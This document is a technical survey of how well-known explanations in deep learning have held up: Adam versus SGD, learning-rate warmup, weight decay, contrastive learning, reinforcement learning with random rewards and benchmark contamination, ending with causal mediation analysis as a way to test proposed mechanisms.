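Two explanations that do not depend on noise followed in 2024. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) attributed Adam's advantage to word frequencies. A few words are very common, but the many rare ones together make up a large share of any text. When the researchers trained a small GPT-2, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam improved on words of every frequency.

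Their toy model shows why gradient descent learns rare words slowly. Each word k has its own weight w_k and its own loss ½w_k², and the total loss is the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the word's frequency π_k. Gradient descent then multiplies w_k by 1 − ηπ_k at every step, where η is the learning rate. If the most common word has a frequency of 0.1, a learning rate of 10 brings its weight to zero in one step, and any rate above 20 makes it diverge. For a word with a frequency of 0.0001, a learning rate of 10 gives a factor of 0.999, so the weight takes 693 steps to halve. Sign descent ignores the size of the gradient, so it moves both weights at the same speed.

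Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues then created an imbalance in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with ten classes of roughly equal size. They added about 10,000 classes with five images each, made by copying existing images and putting a barcode in the corner, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent and Adam had both fitted the original set perfectly. On the altered one, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half, while Adam improved on both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD, as the explanation predicts. But imbalance does not slow gradient descent when the examples hardly overlap, because the network then learns each one separately. The researchers did not claim that imbalance was the only cause of Adam's advantage.

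Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Why Transformers Need Adam*, looked at the network instead of the data. A transformer combines different kinds of parts, such as word embeddings, attention and the layers that process each position, whereas a convolutional image network stacks similar layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the distributions of curvatures between blocks of weights, using a distance that is zero if two distributions match. The average distance over all pairs of blocks was about 0.1 in the two convolutional networks, 53 in BERT, 83 in GPT-2 and 286 in a vision transformer, which classifies images. SGD fell further behind Adam as this average rose.

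The arithmetic is the same as for rare words, with a block's curvature in place of a word's frequency. If one block has curvatures of 1 and 2 and another has 1,000 and 2,000, SGD needs a learning rate below 0.001 to stay stable in the second block, which makes it learn slowly in the first. A separate learning rate for each block would make both easy to train. The two explanations share the premise that one learning rate cannot suit all the weights, but differ on where the unevenness comes from.

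Zhang, Chen and colleagues also intervened on a small, fully connected network, multiplying its layers by different constants to make them less alike, and SGD did steadily worse relative to Adam. Like the barcodes, this shows that a proposed cause can produce a gap, but not how much of the gap in an ordinary language model comes from it. The two papers disagreed about vision transformers trained on the ordinary version of ImageNet, where one found the methods about equal and the other found Adam well ahead.

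*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (August 2026) still defends the block explanation. It proves that, for quadratic functions, Adam's speed depends on the worst single block instead of on the whole range of curvatures. The argument assumes near-separate blocks, and the paper acknowledges that it did not check whether convolutional networks have them.

### Small batches

In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a transformer language model with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They trained it with SGD and with Adam, tuning the learning rate and momentum for each. SGD roughly matched Adam with batches of 64 sequences but fell far behind with batches of 1,024. In longer runs with batches of 8 and 16, SGD beat Adam in models with 410 million and 1 billion weights.

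Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, trained models with batches as small as one sequence. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, SGD without momentum at that batch size matched AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay, at a batch size of 512. However, they had not tuned AdamW for this model. In a model with 124 million weights, where they had tuned it, SGD did slightly worse.

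These results are hard to reconcile with the 2024 explanations in their simplest form. Rare words make up the same share of small batches as of large ones, yet Srećković and colleagues found that SGD fell especially far behind Adam on rare words only with large batches. The block scores of an untrained network don't depend on batch size either.

A calculation in the same paper shows how noise could matter after all. Suppose a weight's true gradient is 0.1, and each example adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 1. SGD's average step is 0.1η at any batch size, because the noise averages out. Sign descent only goes the right way when the measured gradient has the right sign, which is more likely with a larger batch:

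| Batch size | Chance of the right sign | Average step, sign descent | Average step, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 0.08η | 0.1η |
| 100 | 84% | 0.68η | 0.1η |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 1.00η | 0.1η |

With a fixed amount of data, increasing the batch size from 1 to 100 cuts the number of steps by a factor of 100. SGD's total progress falls by the same factor, but sign descent's falls by a factor of only about 12. SGD could compensate with a much higher learning rate, but only up to the stability limit. Since Adam behaves much like sign descent, its progress should fall less than SGD's when the batch grows, as it does in the experiments.

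The 2023 refutation therefore needs a qualification. Noise strongly affects the size of Adam's advantage, even though it does not create it. More noise shrinks the advantage, which is the opposite of what the 2019 explanation implies. The small-batch results show that an account of the gap has to include noise, but they do not support the 2019 explanation.

Part of SGD's lead at small batches came from Adam's settings. Srećković and colleagues kept β₂ at 0.95, which halves a gradient's weight in Adam's running average of squared gradients after about 14 steps. Those steps cover some 7,000 sequences with batches of 512 but only 14 with a batch of one, too few for a reliable average. Marek and colleagues recommend keeping this half-life constant in tokens, which raises β₂ to 0.9999 for a batch of one. Adam then also trains well at that batch size, so the small-batch results show more clearly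 that Adam loses its lead than that SGD overtakes it.

### The 2026 comparison

In *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026) tested the rival explanations in one framework. They trained transformers and other architectures on text, images, human DNA and molecules. For each combination of architecture and data, they searched jointly over the learning rate, momentum and batch size, with 200 runs for their main language model alone. To keep the search manageable, they set β₁ equal to β₂ in most runs. They compared the best SGD run with the best Adam run by final training loss.

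| Explanation under test | Network and data | Batch size | SGD's final loss compared with Adam's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Transformer on web text | 1,024 | 8% higher |
| Attention | Same design, with convolution replacing attention | 1,024 | 10% higher |
| Rare words | Transformer on DNA, five tokens | 256 | 11% higher |
| Imbalanced classes | Transformer predicting a number for each molecule | 1,024 | 20% higher |
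| Unlike parts | Vision transformer on ImageNet-21K | 256 | 12% lower |

The convolution in the second row combines nearby words through fixed filters, so attention cannot be necessary for the gap between Adam and SGD. The DNA data had one token for each of the four bases and one for unread positions. The four bases were about equally common, so no rare base could have held SGD back, yet its loss was still 0.127 higher than Adam's. The molecule task has no classes. On ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 20,000 categories of uneven size, SGD did better than Adam with a transformer, the kind of network that should have favored Adam.

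The last row is weaker evidence against the block explanation than it looks. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues used a modernized vision transformer and did not report its block scores, so its parts may have been more alike than those of the network that scored 286 in 2024. The DNA result is evidence against rare words as a necessary cause, but not against the block explanation, because the DNA network was also a transformer.

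They also repeated an earlier experiment on a deliberately imbalanced subset of ImageNet. With the original vision transformer design, SGD's loss was 0.183 higher than Adam's, much as Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues had found. With a newer design and gradient clipping, the difference fell to 0.012, although the imbalance was the same. Class imbalance can contribute to a gap, but its effect depends on the network and the training recipe.

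The effects of network design were also conditional. With ResNet50 on ImageNet-21K, SGD's loss was 0.797 lower than Adam's. Three changes to the network each reduced this gap when made alone: a different normalization layer, a smoother activation function, and convolutions that treat each channel separately. The reductions were 0.234, 0.213 and 0.143, so SGD still had the lower loss each time. Together, the changes moved the result towards Adam by 1.517, more than twice the sum of their separate effects, and Adam had the lower loss. Giving each cause a single percentage would therefore be misleading, because the effect of one change depends on the others.

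In the language model, some parts benefited much more from Adam than others. Using Adam only for the output layer, which scores the possible next words, and SGD everywhere else removed 69% of the gap. Using Adam only for the word embeddings removed 33%. Using it for the output layer, the embeddings and the normalization layers left SGD's disadvantage at about 1%. The output layer and the embeddings both have separate weights for each word. This fits the rare-word explanation for text, but it would also fit an explanation based on differences between the model's parts.

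Batch size showed the most consistent pattern. With the amount of training data fixed, larger batches shifted the advantage from SGD towards Adam, including in the runs with weight decay. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues call the batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD the crossover batch size. It was largest for the image models, which fits SGD's long success on images. Two settings had no crossover in the tested range. Adam led on DNA even with a batch size of one, and SGD still led for ResNet50 with a batch size of 65,536.

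Their theory allows for all three outcomes. It compares bounds on the progress of sign descent and of SGD with normalized steps, and the result depends on the loss surface, the noise and the number of weights. The theory has not yet been strongly tested, because they assigned networks to its cases based on which method had won. Measuring the relevant properties first and then predicting the crossover would be more convincing.

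With a fixed amount of data, a smaller batch also means more steps. In preliminary runs with a vision transformer, training for more steps at the same batch size shrank the gap between the methods, whichever was ahead. Some of the effect of batch size may therefore come from the number of steps.

Rare words and differences between parts of the model are best classed as narrowed explanations, since each can produce a gap between Adam and SGD in some settings but fails to predict it in others. Adam remains the sensible default for large language models because training on many processors calls for large batches, where Adam usually does better. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues also found Adam less sensitive to its settings than SGD.

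### Warmup

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually from near zero to its target over the first part of training. Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a transformer to translate German into English. Its loss got stuck at around 10 without warmup but fell below 3 with it.

"On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond" attributes Adam's failures without warmup to v, its running average of squared gradients. Early in training, Adam has seen few gradients, so v is unreliable, and a value that happens to be too small makes 1/√v very large. In the paper's model, the variance of this factor is over 100 times higher with an effective sample of 5 gradients than with 500. If so, warmup would help by keeping steps small until v is reliable. To test this, the researchers spent 2,000 steps updating only v, with the weights frozen, and then trained without warmup. Training no longer failed.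 They also introduced RAdam, which scales down Adam's early steps according to the estimated variance.

Ma and Yarats replied the same year in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization* (2019). They rejected the variance analysis and argued that the size of the whole update matters instead. On the first step, after Adam's correction for starting at zero, m equals g and √v equals |g|, so every weight moves by exactly the learning rate, even though 1/√v may have infinite variance. Later, noisy gradients partly cancel in m but not in v. If the gradients were pure noise, with β₁ at 0.9, the typical step would settle at about 0.23 of the learning rate. Adam's first steps are therefore unusually large but not unusually variable.

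They also found that a linear warmup over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, or 2,000 steps when β₂ is 0.999, performed about as well as RAdam. *Ranger21* (2021), which combines several training methods in one optimizer, adopted this rule after similar results. The linear warmup doesn't estimate the variance, so RAdam's success was weak evidence for the variance explanation.

Other evidence also points to a smaller role for the variance of v in the need for warmup. *Analyzing & Reducing the Need for Learning Rate Warmup in GPT Training* (2024) reports that the RAdam correction reduces but does not remove the need for warmup. SGD and Lion, another optimizer, also need warmup in various settings, though neither uses v. In *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (2026), Lion diverged when the warmup was too short.

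Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, found that warmup helps mainly by letting the network tolerate a higher learning rate. With SGD, training becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. If η rises slowly, crossing this limit causes a brief jump in the loss, which pushes the weights into a flatter region where training is stable again. If η starts too high, training can diverge before this happens. In some networks the sharpness also falls by itself early in training, and warmup gives it time to do so.

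For Adam, the relevant sharpness accounts for each weight's separate step size, and its limit is 38/η when β₁ is 0.9. Kalra and Barkeshli found that this adjusted sharpness usually starts high even with large batches, so a shortage of samples cannot be the main problem. Changing the initial value of v lowered the adjusted sharpness and brought benefits similar to those of warmup. In the 2019 experiment with frozen weights, filling v in advance may therefore have helped by lowering the adjusted sharpness as well as by reducing variance. These findings weaken the variance explanation. The explanation based on higher learning rates has held across several designs and for both SGD and Adam, though it predicts little benefit for networks that already start in a flat region.

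### Weight decay

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With SGD the rule becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

where λ sets the strength of the decay. The traditional explanation is that it limits the complexity of the model. In a linear model, large weights let the output change sharply with small changes in the input, so penalizing them favors simpler functions that are less likely to fit noise in the data.

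This reasoning fails for weight vectors that feed directly into a batch normalization layer. These vectors are called scale-invariant because their length has no effect on the output. Shrinking one therefore cannot make the function simpler, but it does change the next training step.

Take w = (3, 4), which has length 5. Moving along w does not affect the loss, so the gradient must be perpendicular to w. Suppose it is (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 the step has length 0.1 and turns w by 0.1/5 = 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees. Now halve w to (1.5, 2). The gradient doubles, because the same movement now turns w twice as far. The step has length 0.2 and turns a vector of length 2.5 by about 0.08 radians, or 4.6 degrees. Halving the weights has made the effective step four times as large:

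effective learning rate = η / ‖w‖²

Without weight decay, every perpendicular step makes w a little longer, because the new w is the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose legs are the old w and the step. The effective learning rate therefore keeps falling. Weight decay counteracts the growth, and the length settles where the two effects balance. At that point each step turns w by about √(2ηλ) radians, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay coefficient. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees.

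If all the decayed weights are scale-invariant and training uses SGD without momentum, a learning rate schedule can replace weight decay exactly. Dropping the decay and multiplying the learning rate by 1/(1 − ηλ)² at every step gives a network that computes the same function at every step. In the example, the learning rate would grow by a factor of about 2.7 over 10,000 steps, and the weights would end up 1.65 times as long as with decay. Any benefit of the decay in that setting must therefore come through the effective learning rate, because the length of the weights has no other effect.

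The derivation does not show why a larger effective learning rate should improve accuracy on new data. One possible link is the proof, mentioned earlier, that gradient descent with weight decay leads normalized networks to flatter solutions. The derivation also applies only to scale-invariant weights. The final layer of a classifier is usually not scale-invariant, and neither are many of the weights in a transformer, so decaying those weights can still limit the function. With Adam, the step hardly depends on the length of the gradient, so halving the length of w roughly doubles the turn instead of quadrupling it. The complexity explanation still applies to linear models and to weights whose length affects the output, but control of the effective learning rate has replaced it for scale-invariant weights.

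## Do methods built on a theory succeed for the reason the theory gives?

Researchers sometimes start with a theory of what training should increase, then design a method to increase it. If the method works, its success may be weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because rival explanations may predict the same success. This problem has come up for contrastive learning, which its inventors derived from mutual information, and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use because they believe that rewarding correct answers teaches a model to reason.

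### Contrastive learning and mutual information

Contrastive learning trains a network called an encoder on unlabeled images. The encoder turns each of two views of an image, such as the top and bottom halves, into a list of numbers called a representation. Training adjusts the encoder so that the representations can be used to tell which two views came from the same image. Researchers hope that a simple classifier can later use these representations to recognize what an image shows.

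The theory is that a good representation keeps as much information as possible. Mutual information measures how much one variable tells us about another:

I(X; Y) = average of log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability of x and y occurring together, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If two fair coins always match, each matching pair has a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/4, so the mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69. For unrelated coins it is log 1, or zero.

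Mutual information is very hard to estimate for long lists of numbers, so contrastive methods maximize a lower bound on it, a quantity that never exceeds the true value. The best-known bound is InfoNCE. For each top half in a batch of K images, a scoring function called the critic looks at all K bottom halves and gives each one a probability of being the right partner. If p is the probability it gives to the true partner, then

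InfoNCE = average of log (K × p)

With 128 images and p = 0.5, this is log 64, or about 4.16. It cannot exceed log 128, or about 4.85. A more flexible critic can make a bound tighter, meaning closer to the true mutual information.

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. They trained encoders on the top and bottom halves of the images, then trained a linear classifier to identify the digit from the representation of the top half. A linear classifier trained directly on the pixels got about 85% right.

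The most telling experiment held constant the mutual information that was supposed to explain the methods' success. Transforming either variable with a reversible function loses no information, so their mutual information stays the same. The experiment therefore used encoders that were reversible by design, which kept the true mutual information at its maximum from the start. Training still raised both the InfoNCE estimate and the classifier's accuracy. Another reversible encoder was trained to make the classifier's task as hard as possible. Its representations were worse for classification than raw pixels, although they contained exactly as much information.

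In another experiment, the encoder could discard information but initially copied its input almost exactly. During training, accuracy rose even as the input became steadily harder to recover from the encoder's output.

Tighter bounds did not help either. Tschannen and colleagues compared three critics. InfoNCE was close to its ceiling with all three, so they also used a second bound. The most flexible critic gave the tightest value of the second bound, but its representations barely beat raw pixels. The simplest critic gave the loosest value and the best representations. The design of the encoder also mattered. When they trained a convolutional encoder and a fully connected one to the same value of the bound, the convolutional one gave clearly better accuracy, though both reach about 94% when trained with labels. Equal bounds don't guarantee equal mutual information, so this comparison is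 weaker evidence than the one with reversible encoders.

For these digit images, the results overturn the claim that contrastive learning works by increasing mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues concluded more cautiously that maximizing mutual information may be a good objective but is clearly not sufficient. They suggested that the methods succeed as a form of metric learning, which trains a network to place related items close together and unrelated ones far apart. With a simple critic and one shared encoder, InfoNCE is the same as an existing metric-learning loss, apart from a constant and a change of sign. This would explain why simple critics work well. It also fits the finding that drawing the wrong partners from the same image or speaker can improve results, even though InfoNCE then no longer bounds mutual information. They did not test this explanation by intervening on the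 distances.

In *A Probabilistic Model behind Self-Supervised Learning*, Bizeul, Schölkopf and Allen (2024) treat each image as the product of content, such as which object it shows, and style, such as the object's position. They derive the apparent link between contrastive training and mutual information from this model instead of treating it as the reason the method works. In their account, contrastive training gathers images with the same content into tight clusters and loses the style. If so, contrastive representations should do badly on tasks that need style. A network they trained directly on their model did better on such tasks, by 14.8% on a set of face photographs, though contrastive methods still recognized content better on more complex images. The loss of style also fits the 2019 finding that training made encoders harder to reverse.

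Bizeul and colleagues also cite a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that, for typical datasets, a theory that ignores the network's design cannot guarantee that a network good at matching views will classify accurately. A complete explanation therefore has to account for the network's design as well as the training objective.

### Random rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards starts from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The model writes several responses to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A widely used version, called GRPO, compares each response with the others in its group:

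advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one response out of four is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. According to the usual explanation, this works because the rewards indicate which responses are correct.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available model with extra training in mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It scored 49.4% before this training.

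| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

In one model family, training with rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain from true rewards. But OLMo2 improved substantially only with true rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with random ones.

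Shao and colleagues proposed that training brings out habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If each kind of answer had kept its original accuracy, that shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%, roughly half the observed gain.

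They then forced the model to begin with a sentence about using Python, which raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. When they withheld rewards from answers containing Python, rewarding the right format no longer helped, but rewarding wrong answers still worked as well as before on MATH-500. The Python habit therefore accounts for part of the effect, and the model must have had other useful habits.

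### Clipping

This doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen any habit. Good and bad responses are equally likely to be rewarded, so the updates should cancel on average. In 2025, Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, a safeguard in GRPO, but said the exact mechanism needed more work. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, they presented clipping as the explanation.

Clipping limits how far one round of training can change the probability of each token, typically to within 20% of its old value. Once a probability passes the upper limit, clipping stops training from raising it further but still lets training lower it. Below the lower limit, the reverse happens. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so the two effects can balance. For a token at 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can reach 1.02, so only the lower limit has an effect,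 which biases the probability upward. Clipping could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

To test this, Shao and colleagues disabled clipping in three ways. The model no longer showed the same rise in accuracy or in its use of Python over 650 steps. But runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025) and got the opposite result. In their runs, the model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the ordinary training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because with random rewards the ordinary signal averages out to zero, while a small,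 consistent bias from clipping could add up over hundreds of steps. The improvements without clipping are stronger evidence, because they show that clipping is not necessary for the gain, though it may contribute in some runs.

### Test questions in the training data

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data may have included MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Qwen never did so on LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release. Random rewards might therefore have helped Qwen recall answers.

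Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Training with true rewards steadily improved its results, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. This is good evidence that the random-reward gain depends on which test is used, but it is less conclusive about memorization, because long sums also differ from competition problems in other ways, such as how much a switch to Python would help. The true rewards in this experiment also gave partial credit for close answers, so they carried more information than a right-or-wrong reward would.

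The prompt may also account for part of the gain. Wu and colleagues found that, without training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH-500 when its official chat format was removed, and that training mostly brought its score up to that level. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team behind the random-reward result, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, also without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to have gained reasoning ability should at least outscore the original model prompted with a few worked examples.

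### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen-Math family. A version of Llama that had been trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards, before the training became unstable. They concluded that contamination cannot explain the effect, and that strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong responses, so fewer wrong responses are rewarded by chance. But the Llama result doesn't rule out contamination, because they report signs of it in both the original Llama and the stronger model.

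Another problem with the formula for the harm done by random rewards is that it does not explain why strong models improve, though it can help explain why their training is steadier. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a combined signal of n(G − n)/G above the group's average. With 12 correct out of 16, that is 3. The expected loss from random rewards is also n(G − n)/G, so on average random rewards leave no signal favoring the correct responses.

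Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, challenged both explanations using OLMo-2, a model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They used newly generated arithmetic word problems, so the model could not have memorized the test. One snapshot started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points on average from random rewards, so memorized test questions can't be the whole explanation. But the effect was erratic. Only four of the eight runs produced the large gains, and only three of the twelve snapshots from that stage of training gained more than 10 points on average.

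They also trained two snapshots on identical responses with identical random rewards, so that luck favored the same wrong answers in both cases:

| Source of the responses | Mean gain, earlier snapshot | Mean gain, later snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier snapshot | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later snapshot | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later snapshot gained more from either set, so the quality of the responses cannot fully explain the difference, and something else about the starting model matters.

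In a further test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run exceeded 23%. A prompt without a question cannot teach arithmetic, so the successful runs probably trained the model to use skills it already had, or to present its answers better.

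Mao and colleagues call the underlying property reachability, meaning how far a model can improve under a given kind of training. The term describes the effect but not the process behind it, which they concede might be superficial. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 survey by Gupta and Joshi, still lists the mechanism as contested and notes that the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

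### A circuit for memorized answers

In January 2026, Yan, Li and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* to look for the cause inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with a version trained on spurious rewards, and treated questions that only the trained version answered correctly as leaked. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorized answer and that later layers adapt to the signal.

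Several methods pointed to these layers. Patching activations from the trained model into the original one restored much of the accuracy up to layer 20, and much less from layer 21 on. A probe separated leaked questions from others best at layer 20. The strongest evidence came from resetting the weights of some layers, in the blocks that process each position separately, to their values before training:

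| Version of the model | Leaked MATH-500 questions | Leaked MinervaMath questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| Trained on spurious rewards | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on MinervaMath, another set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. These layers therefore contribute to the gain but do not produce it alone. A model that kept only the trained weights of layers 18 to 22 scored 46% on MinervaMath, less than the original.

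The tests give much weaker support to the claim that the circuit recalls memorized answers. The original model already got 78% of the supposedly leaked MATH-500 questions right, although the researchers had selected them as ones it got wrong. Many were probably borderline, and almost any disturbance to the model would affect borderline questions more than ones it answers reliably. The main reset experiments compared only the two groups of layers the hypothesis singled out, so they do not show how much damage resetting other layers would do.

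The MinervaMath results are a more direct problem for the claim that the circuit performs recall. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed only 0.37% of them word for word, so there was little sign of memorization. Yet resetting layers 18 to 20 had a larger effect on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Either the completion test missed the contamination or the circuit does something other than recall. A switch to Python or a better answer format could also change the model's internal activations.

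Yan and colleagues also strengthened or suppressed ten neurons per layer, which changed accuracy on contaminated data by about 4 points in either direction at layer 18. But they had chosen these neurons partly for promoting the words of the correct answer, so strengthening them could raise accuracy whether the answer came from memory or from reasoning. The lack of a consistent effect on clean questions, however, counts in favor of their interpretation.

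In a final test, Yan and colleagues suppressed neurons only when a probe flagged a question as leaked. This removed 19 of 128 successes on MATH-500. It could not change the results on LiveMathBench, because the probe flagged none of those questions. Overall, they located layers that matter for part of the gain in this model family, but their account of what those layers do is still a hypothesis.

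### Where true rewards still mattered

Correct answers can still matter for training, despite the random-reward result. Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for true rewards on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Mao and colleagues found a sharper contrast in the last OLMo-2 snapshot before the stage that produced the large random-reward gains. Starting from 2.5%, it gained an average of 79.5 points with true rewards and 4.3 with random ones.

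A model can also learn when many of its rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose relative of the math model, reached 75.9% on MATH-500 with no rewards reversed and 72.0% with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed. At 50%, the rewards carried no information and the model failed to learn.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the usual explanation. On clean problems, the information in the rewards clearly matters. But a large gain by a Qwen2.5-Math model on MATH-500 is little evidence that the rewards taught it anything, which is why the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a control.

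Whether true rewards create new abilities or strengthen existing ones is a separate question. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that this training succeeds only if the starting model already produces the desired behaviour often enough. A model that never finds a right answer is never rewarded for one. But on the newly generated arithmetic problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with true rewards did better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model, so in that case training did more than make the original model's best answers more frequent.

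## Which tests would have caught the errors sooner?

When these explanations appeared, researchers could already have run most of the experiments that later undermined them, since the experiments mostly used small networks and public datasets. The experiments also follow from the structure of a mechanistic explanation, so a method's inventor could have listed them before publishing.

### Method, mediator and outcome

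In a mechanistic explanation, a method changes a mediator, which changes the outcome. The method may also affect the outcome by other routes. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) separates these routes with the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease. The drug's total effect includes both the indirect effect, which comes through the aspirin, and the direct effect, which does not.

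Let Y(a, m) be the outcome when the method is on (a = 1) or off (a = 0) and the mediator has the value m. Let M(1) and M(0) be the values that the mediator takes by itself with and without the method. Then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto use the indirect effect as the formal definition of a causal mechanism.

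Suppose the inventors of a training method called damping find that it halves the drift in a layer's activations, from 8 units to 4, and raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. They conclude that less drift makes the network more accurate. In fact, damping also shortens the largest training steps, and the whole gain comes from that. Four runs would expose the mistake:

| Damping | Drift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
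| Off | 8, its usual value | 70% |
| On | 4, its usual value | 80% |
| On | 8, restored by adding noise | 80% |
| Off | 4, lowered by other means | 70% |

The total effect is 10 points, the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is 0. But the inventors did only the first two runs, which fit their explanation perfectly.

The same shortcut is common in political science. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) reviewed 487 papers from three leading journals in the field and found 161 that tested a mechanism. Only 16 papers used formal mediation analysis, while roughly 40% of the 161 relied on showing that the treatment changed the mediator. Blackwell and colleagues prove that this evidence cannot establish an indirect effect, even in a randomized experiment.

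Measuring the direct effect on a patient would require both treating and not treating the same person. Networks are easier to study in this respect because, as *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out, a researcher can run a network on the same input under any intervention. A researcher can also repeat a training run from the same starting weights. Keeping a mediator at its natural value through thousands of training steps is much harder, so experimenters usually fix it at a chosen level and compare results with and without the training method. Statisticians call the difference a controlled direct effect. Subtracting it from the total effect does not generally give the indirect effect, and *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) reserves the term "indirect effect" for changes that the treatment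 itself would cause in the mediator.

Batch normalization shows why the chosen level matters. In the 110-layer network that Bjorck and colleagues trained, normalization made no difference at a learning rate of 0.0001 but was essential at 0.1. The controlled direct effect is therefore about zero at one rate and very large at the other. The gain requires both normalization and the high rate. By the formulas above, the direct effect is about zero and the indirect effect is negative, although the total effect is large. To make the direct and indirect effects sum to the total, we have to measure the indirect effect with the method switched on, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)).

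### Define and measure the mediator

The easiest test is to define the mediator as a measurable quantity and check whether the method changes it in the predicted direction. If it doesn't, the explanation is doubtful. This test would have caught the error in the covariate shift explanation of batch normalization. Lipton and Steinhardt complain that the 2015 paper never specifies how to measure the change in distributions. When the MIT group measured it in 2018, normalization either barely reduced the shift or increased it. Measuring smoothness over a single training step would also have exposed the weakness in the smoothness explanation that replaced this one.

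A null result doesn't always rule out a mediator, because an average can hide a real one. If a method raises a quantity in half the layers and lowers it equally in the other half, the average stays the same even though both changes may matter. Blackwell and colleagues show that a zero average rules out the mediator only if the method never moves it in opposite directions in different cases. A poor measure can also hide a real mediator, as Maric, Wiers and Prins (2012) warn in *Ten Ways to Improve the Use of Statistical Mediation Analysis*, a guide for research on therapy for young people.

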